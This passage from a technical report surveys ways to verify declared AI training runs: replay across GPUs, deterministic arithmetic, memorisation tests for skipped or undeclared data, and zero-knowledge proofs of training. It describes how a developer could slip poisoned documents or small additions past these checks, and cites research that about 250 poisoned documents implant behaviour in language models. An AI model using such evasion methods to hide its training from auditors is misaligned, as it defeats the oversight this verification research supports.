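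Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image model with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2. The auditor's final weights matched the trainer's exactly for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct its own rounding only 20 to 25 times per step, although each step's log had at least 92 million entries. Logging increased the trainer's time by 20–40%, and following the log increased the auditor's by 30–70%.

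The log's size is a serious obstacle for large runs. A GPT-2 step with 512 tokens produced 18 MB of compressed log. At that rate per token, the example run's 2 trillion tokens would produce about 70 petabytes, and the actual log would be even bigger because the run's model is larger than GPT-2. A developer whose machines can repeat their own results exactly could presumably recreate the log for only the intervals that the verifier selects, but the experiments didn't test this.

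The log also gives the trainer a little freedom. A trainer that knows which GPU the auditor uses can choose the rounding direction in borderline cases. With n such cases, it can choose among 2ⁿ models, all of which come from the declared data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

### Fixing the order or avoiding rounding

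A developer doesn't need a log if every chip adds numbers in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) introduces a software library called RepOps that fixes this order. Only the additions within each entry of a matrix have to follow it, so a chip can still compute different entries in parallel. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer with RepOps on an A100 GPU, and nearly five times as long on an older T4. This version of RepOps covered only 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU.

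Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since extended it to a cluster. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and they hashed the training state at every step. Anyone can repeat a step on a single machine, such as an Apple computer, and check that every bit matches.

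They also had to fix the order in which the GPUs combine their gradients and make the order of the data independent of the number of GPUs. They replaced the chips' random number generators, because different chips generate different numbers from the same seed. Chips also differ in how they treat numbers very close to zero, so the library rounds these to zero everywhere.

Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard optimised software, depending on the number of GPUs. Few commercial developers would accept this slowdown, because the example run would take 350,000 to 460,000 GPU-hours and cost $700,000 to $910,000 instead of about $130,000.

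Rhyner and colleagues found a cheaper solution for 4-bit training. If a chip adds without rounding, the order no longer matters. The numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that a 32-bit sum can often hold the exact result. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the entries in a row of one matrix, and b₁, b₂ and so on the matching entries of the other, all expressed as whole numbers of a small common unit. The chip's ordinary result is exact in any order if

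|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴,

because every partial sum then fits into the 24 binary digits that the 32-bit format provides. The numbers must also stay within the format's overall range. The system checks the condition with a quick upper bound and recalculates exactly where the check fails. On web text, 99.2% of the sums met the condition.

With this system, an 8-billion-parameter model had exactly the same weights and optimizer state after 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips. The results also stayed the same when the number of GPUs changed during the run. On larger inputs, each step took 12–61% longer than the same 4-bit training without exact sums. The same slowdown would add 8,000 to 41,000 GPU-hours, or $16,000 to $81,000, to the example run, which has a model of the same size. The tests used at most four GPUs, so the slowdown on a large cluster is still uncertain.

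Developers have their own reasons to want training runs they can repeat exactly. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) compares training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and hardware faults, which can otherwise go unnoticed for weeks. But developers have to set up reproducible training before the run starts.

### Finding the first disputed operation

Arun and colleagues use exact repetition to settle disputes cheaply. In their setting, called refereed delegation, a client gives the same training job to two or more trainers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong:

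1. The referee compares hashes of the trainers' checkpoints to find the first training step with different results, much as in the search for a disputed step described earlier. The trainers repeat the disputed interval to supply the hashes in between.
2. They break this step down into operations, such as matrix multiplications and the optimizer's updates, and send a hash for each operation that covers its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
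3. If they disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation that both accepted. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recalculates that one operation.

The last calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. In the example run, each trainer would first have to repeat one interval of 1,000 steps, which takes 133 GPU-hours.

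If at least one trainer is honest, the referee always accepts the honest result. If all of them are dishonest and submit different results, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that trainer's false result. If they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute. The client therefore needs trainers that are unlikely to collude.

The procedure also requires reproducible arithmetic, because rounding differences could otherwise cause a dispute between two honest trainers. *TAO* (2025) relaxes this requirement for running finished models by setting a separate tolerance for each operation.

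Two training runs take at least twice as much compute as one. If RepOps also made each run 67% slower, both runs of the example job would take about 224,000 GPU-hours, 3.3 times the original. A customer might pay for this if the model were small and valuable. But a leading laboratory would be very unlikely to give a competitor the data and algorithm needed to train the same model.

A regulator could still use the dispute procedure after a sampled replay. If the developer and the regulator get different results for one interval, they can act as the procedure's two trainers. A neutral party could then resolve the dispute by recalculating one operation, and would see little of the developer's data. This would be especially useful between treaty partners, since neither side is likely to trust the other's account of a failed replay.

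### Measuring honest differences

*OVIG* allows rounding differences but sets the tolerance by measuring them. It is designed for customers who pay another company to train an existing model further. Before that training starts, the customer or someone it appoints calibrates the test:

1. They train honestly for a short stretch and save the checkpoints.
2. They replay each interval on several types of GPU.
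3. At the end of each replay, they compute the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones.
4. They measure the difference for each weight and record the percentiles, such as the size that 90% of the differences stay below.
5. They multiply these values by three to get the boundary.

During an audit, a committee replays randomly chosen intervals and rejects the run if any percentile exceeds its limit. Percentiles can reveal a large change in a small group of weights, which a single overall distance may hide. Comparing gradients also accounts for how much a change affects the loss. For a small change δ in the weights, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

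The experiments covered two language models (Qwen3-4B and BERT-large), the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The calibration used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. When the boundary was set using the first 100 steps, without the safety factor of three, the test wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps.

Even with the safety factor, the highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, which occurred when a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems was reused for a dataset of general instructions. At that rate, an honest developer would have a 42% chance of at least one false rejection in 50 replays, if errors are independent. The verifier should therefore calibrate on the declared dataset and repeat any rejected interval on other chips before accusing the developer.

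No attack in the evaluation passed. The test caught trainers that skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at a lower precision than declared or altered the inputs. It also stopped the targeted attack described earlier, which changed 86 of 100 selected answers from Qwen3-4B when there was no check. The strongest version of that attack that stayed within the boundary changed none of those answers, even with intervals of 2,000 steps.

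Longer intervals also save a lot of storage and checking. With 2,000-step intervals and a five-member committee checking 5% of them, verification added 14.3% to the computation of an unverified run, not counting the initial calibration. The training job was small, adjusting only 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights with plain gradient descent.

That job had a million steps, or 500 intervals, so the committee would replay 25. If five intervals were false, it would have only a 23% chance of selecting any of them. The system compensates with a deposit, about $490 in this case, that the training company loses if it fails the audit. The deposit deters only a cheat motivated by money.

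*OVIG* doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer's state, so a developer in the example run might alter Adam's averages instead of the weights. Deviations within the boundary also pass, and the tests can't rule out a cleverer attack that exploits this. The method doesn't keep data private during audits, and the customer has to trust the calibration and a majority of the committee.

### Choosing a method

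| Situation | Suitable check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier can use the same chips, software and cluster layout | Deterministic mode and exact comparison | Access to matching machines |
| The hardware differs, but the developer prepared for the check | Logged rounding, a fixed order or exact sums | Slower training or a very large log |
| The hardware differs and the run is already finished | A calibrated boundary on sampled intervals | Small manipulations can pass |
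| A second party trained the same model reproducibly | Search for the first disputed operation | At least twice the cost, and one party must be honest |

Matching the hardware usually adds the least overhead. Common training software has a deterministic mode that makes a machine repeat its own results exactly, and Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for one such system from NVIDIA. *DiFR* (2025), which covers running finished models, also recommends exact comparison when hardware and software are fixed, and statistical tests when they vary.

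Exact comparison works for both full and sampled checks. A verifier who repeats the whole run only needs to compare the final hash. A verifier who replays a sample can count any mismatch as a failure once a second replay has ruled out a hardware fault. Allowing a tolerance works only for sampled checks of fairly short intervals.

A regulator that expects to audit large runs should therefore require deterministic training and arrange access to matching machines before they start. If it waits until a run is over, it may have to rely on a calibrated boundary between rounding differences and cheating, and a careful developer could hide small changes within that boundary.

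## Detecting undeclared data and data that was never used

Replay checks only the intervals that a verifier has enough compute to repeat. Choi and colleagues therefore designed tests that take less compute and cover every interval of a run, and they use the results to decide which intervals to replay. The tests look for undeclared training data and for declared data that the developer never used.

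Data that was declared but never used is easier to detect than undeclared data, because the verifier has the text and can measure whether the model learned from it. With undeclared data, the verifier has no text to test and may not know what kind to look for. It has to rely on side effects, such as weights that moved further than the declared data would explain.

### The traces of recent data

A language model's loss is unusually low on text it has just trained on. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and fades as the model trains on other data. Choi and colleagues measure it by comparing a passage d with a validation set, which is text that the developer keeps out of training:

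M(d, W) = average loss on the validation set − loss on d.

Both losses come from the same checkpoint W. The validation set consists of the last documents in the committed random order, so the developer can't hand-pick them.

A high M doesn't show that the model trained on d, because d may simply be easy to predict. The tests therefore use the change in M over an interval, from checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁ to checkpoint Wᵢ:

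ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

The figures in this example are invented.

| Text | Loss before | Loss after | M before | M after | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set (average) | 2.50 | 2.49 | – | – | – |
| Passage the model trained on | 2.60 | 2.41 | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Easy passage it did not train on | 2.30 | 2.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The easy passage has the higher M at both checkpoints, but only the other passage's M rose during the interval.

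Later research found similar traces with other methods. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that language models memorise more of the data they saw late in training and keep detectable traces of the order of earlier data. According to *Fresh in memory* (2025), a model's internal activations encode how recently it learned something, and this signal remains after long periods of further training on shuffled data.

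### Testing the order and the amount of data

The order test checks whether the data declared for an interval fits the checkpoint at the end of that interval. The verifier picks random passages from that data and counts how many have a ΔM above the median for the whole dataset. If the developer trained on something else during the interval, each passage has an even chance of being above the median.

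Suppose 56 of 100 passages are above it. That is weak evidence, because a false declaration would produce at least that many about 14% of the time. But it would produce 560 or more of 1,000 only about once in 12,000 times. The verifier can pool passages from all the intervals, so it needs only a few from each.

Because the order depends on every document in the dataset, a match is good evidence that the developer used the dataset it committed to. The test can't show where in an interval the model saw a passage, so the developer has to save at least two checkpoints per pass through the data.

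The skipping test estimates how much of an interval's data the developer left out. The verifier finds the value of ΔM that 10% of the validation passages fall below, and then counts the declared passages below it. Passages that the model trained on are rarely that low, while skipped passages are that low about as often as validation passages. If the developer skipped a fraction κ of the data, the share of declared passages below the line is

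F = (1 − κ) · F₀ + κ · 10%,

where F₀ is the share after honest training. The verifier doesn't know F₀, but F₀ can't be negative, so κ can't be larger than F ÷ 10%. Choi and colleagues call this ratio λ. If F₀ is 0.5%, for example, λ takes these values:

| Data skipped | Declared passages below the line (F) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.975% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5.25% | 0.53 |

Since λ is only an upper limit, a high value doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything. A model that memorises little will have a high λ even after honest training. The verifier should treat a high value as a reason to replay the interval.

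The formula also assumes that the developer skipped passages at random. A developer that wants credit for safety training it didn't do would skip only the safety documents, and these may be too few to change the result for a whole interval. A verifier who cares about these documents should sample them separately and compare them with safety documents from the validation set.

### What the experiments caught and missed

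Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They also tested three open models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI published the exact order of Pythia's training data.

With GPT-2, M was highest for each interval's data at the checkpoint right after that interval. This pattern disappeared when the researchers paired the checkpoints with a wrong data order, but it remained when the model went through the same data a second time.

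The traces were clearer in larger models. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they became hard to see near the end of training, when the learning rate was low, and λ was too high to be useful. In the 1-billion-parameter model they remained clear to the end. Choi and colleagues report that an honest run of that model had a λ of only about 0.05, even with 5,000 steps between checkpoints. This is encouraging for the example run, although its model is eight times as large as any they tested.

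The researchers then simulated several false declarations.

| False declaration | Traces of the declared data | Movement of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the start of one run to the end of another | Traces of earlier intervals stop abruptly at the join | One large jump |
| Made up checkpoints by averaging two real ones in different proportions | Expected pattern missing | Several smaller jumps |
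| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data | λ higher than in the honest run | Not the main evidence |
| Added 50% more text of the same kind to one interval | No visible difference | Suspicious spike |
| Added 5% of computer code to one interval of web text | No visible difference | Suspicious spike |

The averaged checkpoints show why the verifier should use several tests. Choi and colleagues chose the proportions so that the validation loss fell as smoothly as in an honest run, but the memorisation test still exposed the checkpoints when run on 1% of the data. A developer could create the missing traces of memorisation by briefly training each averaged checkpoint on the declared data, but Choi and colleagues point out that this would move the weights further, which might also be noticeable.

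The memorisation tests missed both kinds of added data because the model had also trained on all the declared data. The only evidence was that the weights had moved too far. Replaying the suspicious intervals then confirmed the additions. In another experiment, on the smallest Pythia model, replay detected an addition of one thirty-second of an interval's data.

### Cost and the choice of intervals to replay

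The tests add about 1.3% to the computation of the training run if the verifier samples 1% of the data. For each interval, the verifier computes the loss on four samples of that size:

1. The interval's declared data at the checkpoint before it.
2. The same data at the checkpoint after it.
3. The validation set.
4. Passages from the whole run.

Computing a loss takes a third as much arithmetic as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or 1.3%.

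For the example run, this comes to about 890 GPU-hours, or $1,800, compared with $13,000 for 50 replays. The verifier could probably use less compute, because one percent of an interval is 40 million tokens in the example run but was about 5 million in the GPT-2 experiment. If 5 million tokens per interval were enough here too, the tests would take about 110 GPU-hours. They also need only the 16 GB working copy of each checkpoint, because computing a loss doesn't involve the optimizer's state. Rounding differences between chips should matter little, because the tests compare large numbers of passages and don't require exact weights.

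In their full procedure, Choi and colleagues put an interval on the replay list if it shows any of these signs:

- The order test fails even after the verifier has tested a larger sample. The verifier may also reject the record outright at this point.
- λ is higher than the verifier is willing to accept.
- The validation loss jumps up or down at the checkpoint.
- The weights moved much further, or much less far, than in neighbouring intervals.

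The verifier adds some random intervals to the list in case the developer added undeclared data to every interval. The weights would then move further throughout the run, so no interval would look unusual compared with its neighbours. Replaying a few random intervals shows how far the declared data alone would have moved the weights.

When the verifier replays each interval on the list, it measures the error as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during that interval.

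Choi and colleagues leave the exact thresholds for flagging an interval to future work. The thresholds considerably affect how much compute verification takes, since the verifier applies each one 500 times in the example run. If each of the four checks wrongly flagged 1% of honest intervals, the verifier would replay up to 20 intervals unnecessarily. Replaying 20 would take another 2,700 GPU-hours, three times as many as the tests themselves.

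Random replays also guard against invented statistics. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), one scientist trains a model and records summary statistics about the gradients at every step, and a second scientist compares them with those from a reference run. This exposed some kinds of tampering, such as reversing the direction of many gradients. But when a cheat skipped the training and submitted statistics copied from genuine training, no statistical detector in the study could tell them from those of an honest run. Replaying random segments, chosen after the cheat had committed to the run, caught these fabricated runs.

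The models in that study had at most 500,000 parameters, and the reference run made the check use more compute than retraining the model. The tests by Choi and colleagues are harder to pass with copied figures, because the verifier computes the losses itself from the committed checkpoints.

### Why small additions escape

A developer could prepare a harmless dataset and a forbidden one, commit to both separately, and alternate between them during a single run. The checkpoints would then contain traces of both datasets in the right order. The developer could show the verifier either dataset as the full training data, and that dataset would pass the memorisation tests. Choi and colleagues treat this as a case of added data, which the verifier has to detect from the movement of the weights.

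That works for large additions. If the forbidden dataset is as big as the harmless one, a single replay should show that the weights moved too far. The 20 billion tokens of pirated books from the earlier example are harder to detect. If they are spread evenly over the run, they add only 1% to each interval, a third of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. An exact replay would still expose them, but a replay that has to allow for rounding differences might not.

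The developer could also leave out 1% of the declared data so that the total stays the same. In the skipping example, λ would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.06. The verifier could measure such a small difference by sampling enough passages, but it wouldn't know that an honest run would have given 0.05. To find out, it would have to replay some intervals and compute λ for the results.

Choi and colleagues concede that their methods can't detect a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals. Work since 2023 has confirmed this weakness. Reuel and colleagues list detecting small additions of harmful data as an open problem, and the memorisation tests did poorly on added data in Liu and Sharma's comparison, described earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also notes that Choi and colleagues' methods have had only limited experimental testing.

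Other researchers try to infer the unknown data from the weights. *WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's fine-tuning data. On GPT-2-Small, its average error was about 12 percentage points. Such an estimate might show a verifier that a model declared as trained on news was also trained on a lot of computer code, but it would not reveal pirated books that made up 1% of the data.

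*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) starts from the weights before and after fine-tuning and searches for data that would have been as effective as the real data. A verifier could do the same for a suspicious training interval, since it has the checkpoints from before and after it. The result would suggest what kind of data to ask the developer about, but it wouldn't prove that the developer used any particular document, because different texts can have similar effects on a model.

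### A few hundred documents

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents can implant a narrow behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, almost regardless of how much other data the models train on (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, October 2025). Anthropic cautions that this may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The example model's size is within the tested range, but it trains on nearly eight times as many tokens as the largest model in the study.

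The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens.

| Part of the example run | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 2 trillion | 0.000021%, or about 1 in 4.8 million |
| One interval between checkpoints | 4 billion | 0.01% |
| One batch | 4 million | 10.5% |

Even if all 250 documents fell into a single interval, they would be about 300 times smaller than the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested. They would have almost no effect on how far the weights moved in that interval. Training on them would take one GPU about 50 seconds, so accounting for all the developer's computing time wouldn't reveal them either.

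The developer may also have included the documents in the declared data, either on purpose or by collecting them from the web without noticing. The declaration would then be true and the record would pass every test in this section, so the verifier would have to find the documents by searching the data. If the dataset contains 2 billion documents, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including any of the 250.

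### Which claims a verifier can test

The memorisation tests can support claims that the developer used at least a certain share of the declared data. If λ is 0.10 for an interval, the developer skipped at most about 10% of that interval's data, so the model trained on at least about 90% of it. The verifier needs only the checkpoints and samples of the declared data to establish this.

To show that the developer used only the declared data, the verifier needs a record of every training step, in which each step begins with the exact weights and optimizer state that the previous step produced. If the record has a gap, the developer could have trained on anything during it. No sample of the declared data can rule out the use of other data.

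| Claim | Suitable evidence | Needs a record of every step? |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on at least 90% of the declared data | Skipping test | No |
| The developer used the data in the declared order | Order test | No |
| The run was not twice as long as declared | Movement of the weights and a few random replays | No |
| The model trained on one particular document | Its ΔM, which is weak evidence for a single document | Yes, for a reliable answer |
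| The model trained on no pirated books | Complete record, sampled replays and a search of the recorded data | Yes |
| The model trained on no undeclared documents at all | Complete record and a replay of every step | Yes |

Testing for a single document is difficult because ΔM varies a lot between passages. Many passages that a model was trained on have a lower ΔM than passages it wasn't trained on, so the tests become reliable only with large samples. Someone without access to the checkpoints can look for traces of the document in the finished model, but has less evidence.

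Even a complete record leaves some uncertainty unless the verifier replays every step. Suppose the developer of the example run hid one undeclared document in each of 250 steps. A verifier who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If all 250 documents were in the same step, the chance would be 1%. A regulator that wants to rule out such a small addition would have to repeat the whole run or use a method that checks every step, such as a cryptographic proof of the entire training.

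## Proving the training without revealing data or weights

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of a training run, ruling out the use of even one undeclared document, without showing the verifier any data or weights. So far, the computation required has limited such proofs to small models and single training steps.

### The public statement and the hidden witness

In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, defined what such a proof has to establish. The developer publishes a commitment to its dataset and another to its finished weights, and then proves this statement:

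*The developer knows a dataset D that matches the first commitment and weights W that match the second, and training on D with algorithm A produces W.*

The verifier receives the commitments, the proof and a description of the training algorithm A, including the network design, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. The dataset, the weights and every number computed during training form the witness, the hidden information that makes the statement true.

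Completeness and soundness mean the same as before, but the chance that a false statement passes is now negligible. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who knows only the public statement can generate fake proof transcripts that no feasible computation can tell from real ones. The verifier therefore can't learn anything from a real transcript except that the statement is true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people often call any short proof "zero-knowledge", although a short proof may still leak information.

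The statement must also fix the starting weights and the seed to rule out the trivial history from the first section. As with replay, someone still has to read A.

### Turning a training step into equations

Most proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, much as hours wrap around at twelve. The developer rewrites each training step as equations between such numbers. For a model with a single weight w that predicts y as w · x, and a loss of half the squared error, the equations are

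e = w · x − y,  g = e · x,  w′ = w − η · g.

If w = 3, x = 2, y = 5 and η = 0.1, the error e is 1, the gradient g is 2 and the new weight w′ is 2.8. The developer has to prove that the equations hold without revealing w, x, y or any of the results.

Since 0.1 and 2.8 are not whole numbers, the system uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a small unit. With a unit of one thousandth, 0.1 becomes 100 and 2 becomes 2,000. Their product is 200,000 millionths, so the program divides by 1,000 to get back to thousandths. It drops any remainder, and the developer must prove that the remainder was between 0 and 999. These steps follow every multiplication, and Garg and colleagues identify them as a large part of the computation needed for the proof.

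Language models spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying matrices, and every entry in the product is a sum. The sum-check protocol proves a sum without making the verifier add it up. Here is how it works for the four numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2:

1. The developer finds a formula that produces the numbers. In this case f(x, y) = 3 + x − 2y gives them at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). It commits to f and claims that the sum is 10.
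2. It adds f(x, 0) and f(x, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The formula 4 + 2x gives 14, so f(5, 0) and f(5, 1) should add up to 14.
4. The developer sends f(5, y) = 8 − 2y. The values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 6, which do add up to 14.
5. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, where 8 − 2y gives −6. The developer opens its commitment at this one point, and f(5, 7) is indeed −6.

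A developer that claimed a sum of 11 would have to send a false line in step 2. That line crosses the true one at most once, so at a random x it almost certainly gives a wrong value, which the developer has to defend with another false line. The opening in step 5 then exposes the false claim. Real systems choose x from far more numbers than this example does; *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses about 2²⁵⁴. Each round halves the table, so a table with 8 billion entries takes only 33 rounds. The zero-knowledge version hides the intermediate formulas behind commitments.

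Some operations, such as the exponentials that turn a model's scores into probabilities, have no simple equation. For these, the system publishes a table of correct input-output pairs, and the developer proves that each of its hidden pairs appears there. Suppose each pair has a code number, the hidden codes are 2, 2 and 5, and the table contains the codes 1 to 5. The developer shows that, for a random β,

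1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5).

The right side contains only terms for table entries, each multiplied by how often the entry occurs. A hidden 7 would add 1/(β + 7) to the left side, and no combination of terms on the right could balance it except for a very unlikely choice of β.

The developer can compute each of the verifier's random choices from a hash of everything the developer has sent so far. The developer can then write the whole proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

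### Joining the steps

The developer could prove each step separately, as long as each proof starts from the weights that the previous step produced. But the verifier would then have to check 500,000 proofs for the example run. The system of Liao and colleagues takes 3.73 seconds to check one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, so checking every step at that rate would take about 520 hours. The commitments that accompany the proofs would fill 116 TB.

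Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a system called Kaizen. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a developer can prove that it has checked one. After each training step, the developer proves both that the step is correct and that it holds a valid proof for all the steps before it. The final proof covers the whole run. It is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset.

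### Fixed-point arithmetic and what the chips computed

Developers train large models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently from fixed-point arithmetic. Weights from an honest floating-point run therefore don't satisfy the fixed-point equations, so a developer can only prove a run that it carried out in fixed point.

Jia and colleagues found that rounding differences build up over a long run, so the developer can't treat the fixed-point run as a close copy of the floating-point one. If the developer releases the floating-point model but proves the fixed-point run, the proof is about a different model. It would have to release the fixed-point model instead, after training it on chips built for floating-point arithmetic. In experiments by Garg and colleagues, training took about 1 second with the processor's ordinary number format and 11.5 seconds with the 128-bit numbers that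 the proof required.

### What the proofs have cost

Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The developer needed 518 seconds to produce the proof, plus 3,690 seconds for checks on the data that could be reused for other models. The total was 70 minutes, compared with one second for ordinary training, and it excludes a preparatory phase that they didn't time. The verifier needed less than half a minute.

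Garg and colleagues reached this speed by combining two kinds of proof. The usual short proofs are slow to produce, and most need the whole computation in memory at once. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory at 2,000 records. In the other kind, the developer simulates several parties who compute together on random-looking shares of the data. The developer commits to what each party saw, then reveals this for a few parties that the verifier picks at random. This method handles the rounding after each multiplication with little computation, but the proof grows in proportion to the length of the computation. Garg and colleagues use it for the rounding and use short proofs for the rest.

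Kaizen extended proofs of training to neural networks. Proving one step of VGG-11, an image model with 10 million weights, took 15 minutes for a batch of 16 pictures. VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues, later extended them to language models, but only for LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small added set of weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one step took 249 seconds on a single GPU, and the commitments took another 554 seconds.

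The table multiplies these times by the 500,000 steps of the example run.

| System | Contents of one step | Time per step | Time for 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | 16 pictures, 10 million weights, all updated | 15 minutes | 125,000 hours (14 years) |
| VeriLoRA, proof only | 1 text, 13 billion weights, only the small added set updated | 249 seconds | 35,000 hours (4 years) |
| VeriLoRA with commitments | The same | 803 seconds | 112,000 hours (13 years) |

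The VeriLoRA figures are close to the 67,000 GPU-hours of the training itself only because each VeriLoRA step processes so little data. A step in the example run processes 4 million tokens. At 2,000 tokens per text, that is 2,000 texts per step, which raises the total to about 220 million GPU-hours, 3,300 times as many as the training took. A proof of pretraining would also have to cover the updates to every weight and to Adam's averages, which VeriLoRA doesn't have to prove. On the other hand, the example model has fewer than 13 billion parameters, and a developer could spread the work over many machines. The estimate therefore gives only a rough indication of scale.

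*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates a much higher overhead, about 500,000 times the training compute. Proving the example run would then take 33 billion GPU-hours and cost $67 billion. By either estimate, a full proof of a large pretraining run is impractical, but a proof is already affordable for the simple models that a bank might use to assess loans.

### Proving that a record is or is not in the data

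A rights holder can't learn from a proof of training alone whether a particular work was used, because the dataset stays hidden. In *PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023), a government body first verifies the training and endorses the commitments to the model and its dataset. Rights holders can then ask the developer to use a Merkle tree to prove that a particular record is or is not in that dataset.

Sun and Zhang tested these membership proofs on a set of 50,000 pictures. With SHA-256, the proof that 1,000 pictures were absent took 7,163 hashes and 53 milliseconds to check. The proof that 1,000 pictures were present took 246,158 hashes and 17 seconds. These sizes are consistent with a tree in which the 256 binary digits of a record's hash give its path from the root. A record that is present lies at the end of the full 256-step path, while the path for an absent record reaches an empty branch after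 about 15 steps. With the 2 billion documents of the example run, it would reach one after about 31 steps, so a proof that a book is absent would take up roughly a kilobyte.

The proofs were always right, while the best statistical test on the finished model was right at most 63.7% of the time. But the statistical test doesn't need the developer's cooperation, and the proofs, like all hashes, work only for exact copies. The experiments also tested only the proofs of membership, not the proof of training that has to accompany them.

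Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft, combines the two for a case in which both datasets are secret. A bank suspects that a lending company trained a model on stolen customer records, but it can't show those records to an auditor without exposing its customers again. The thesis proposes the following:

1. Before the training, the bank publishes a commitment to its records.
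2. The company publishes a commitment to its training data and later a proof of each training step.
3. The auditor checks the training proofs, and also checks for each training record whether it is in the bank's set, without seeing the contents of either dataset.

Sharma tested this on credit card data with up to 23 features per customer. Proving a training step took the company about 3 seconds, and each membership check took 4.5 milliseconds and 20 KB. The protocol matched every record that came from the bank and no others. It covers only linear and logistic regression. With this protocol, checking every document in the example run would take 2,500 hours and 40 TB for the membership checks alone. When a rights holder has only a few thousand works, looking those up in the developer's tree takes less time and data.

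The thesis also has a serious gap, because it doesn't ensure that the training proof and the membership check use the same data table. The training proof uses commitments to columns (all incomes, all ages), while the membership check uses commitments to rows, one per customer. The company could therefore train on the stolen records, commit to harmless rows, and pass both checks. Sharma acknowledges this and makes closing the gap the top priority for future work.

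### Proving samples of a floating-point run

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the 500,000-fold estimate applies to a way of building proofs that developers could avoid. They propose proving only a random sample of the operations, and proving them in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training step. It proves one complete step on examples that the auditor picks at random.
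2. During training, the GPUs compute a Merkle root for each of six intermediate results in every layer and link these roots into a chain of hashes. The auditor's devices on the cluster's network also record hashes of the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent the whole chain.
3. After signing the end of the chain, the auditor picks steps, intermediate results and individual entries at random.
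4. The developer loads the weights for a chosen step and repeats it on its own GPUs.
5. The developer passes the requested numbers to a zkVM, the kind of proof-producing virtual machine described earlier. The zkVM proves that the numbers match the published roots and that each sampled entry follows from its inputs under the chip's rounding rules.

To prove a floating-point operation, the zkVM splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits and treats them as whole numbers. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations, and checking every operation in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B would take 5.5 × 10¹⁸ equations. At the assumed rate of a million equations a second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would need about 170 years. Sampling 4,605 entries from most of the matrix products, and fewer from the attention calculation, reduces the time to 7 hours and the cost to about $14,000.

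A random sample of 4,605 entries from a product in which 1% of the entries are wrong has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing every error. But if only one entry in 34 million is wrong, a sample of that size has about a 1 in 7,300 chance of including it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how small a deviation could still help someone cheat.

The table gives their estimates for a run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B that costs $100 million.

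| Item | Share of the training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
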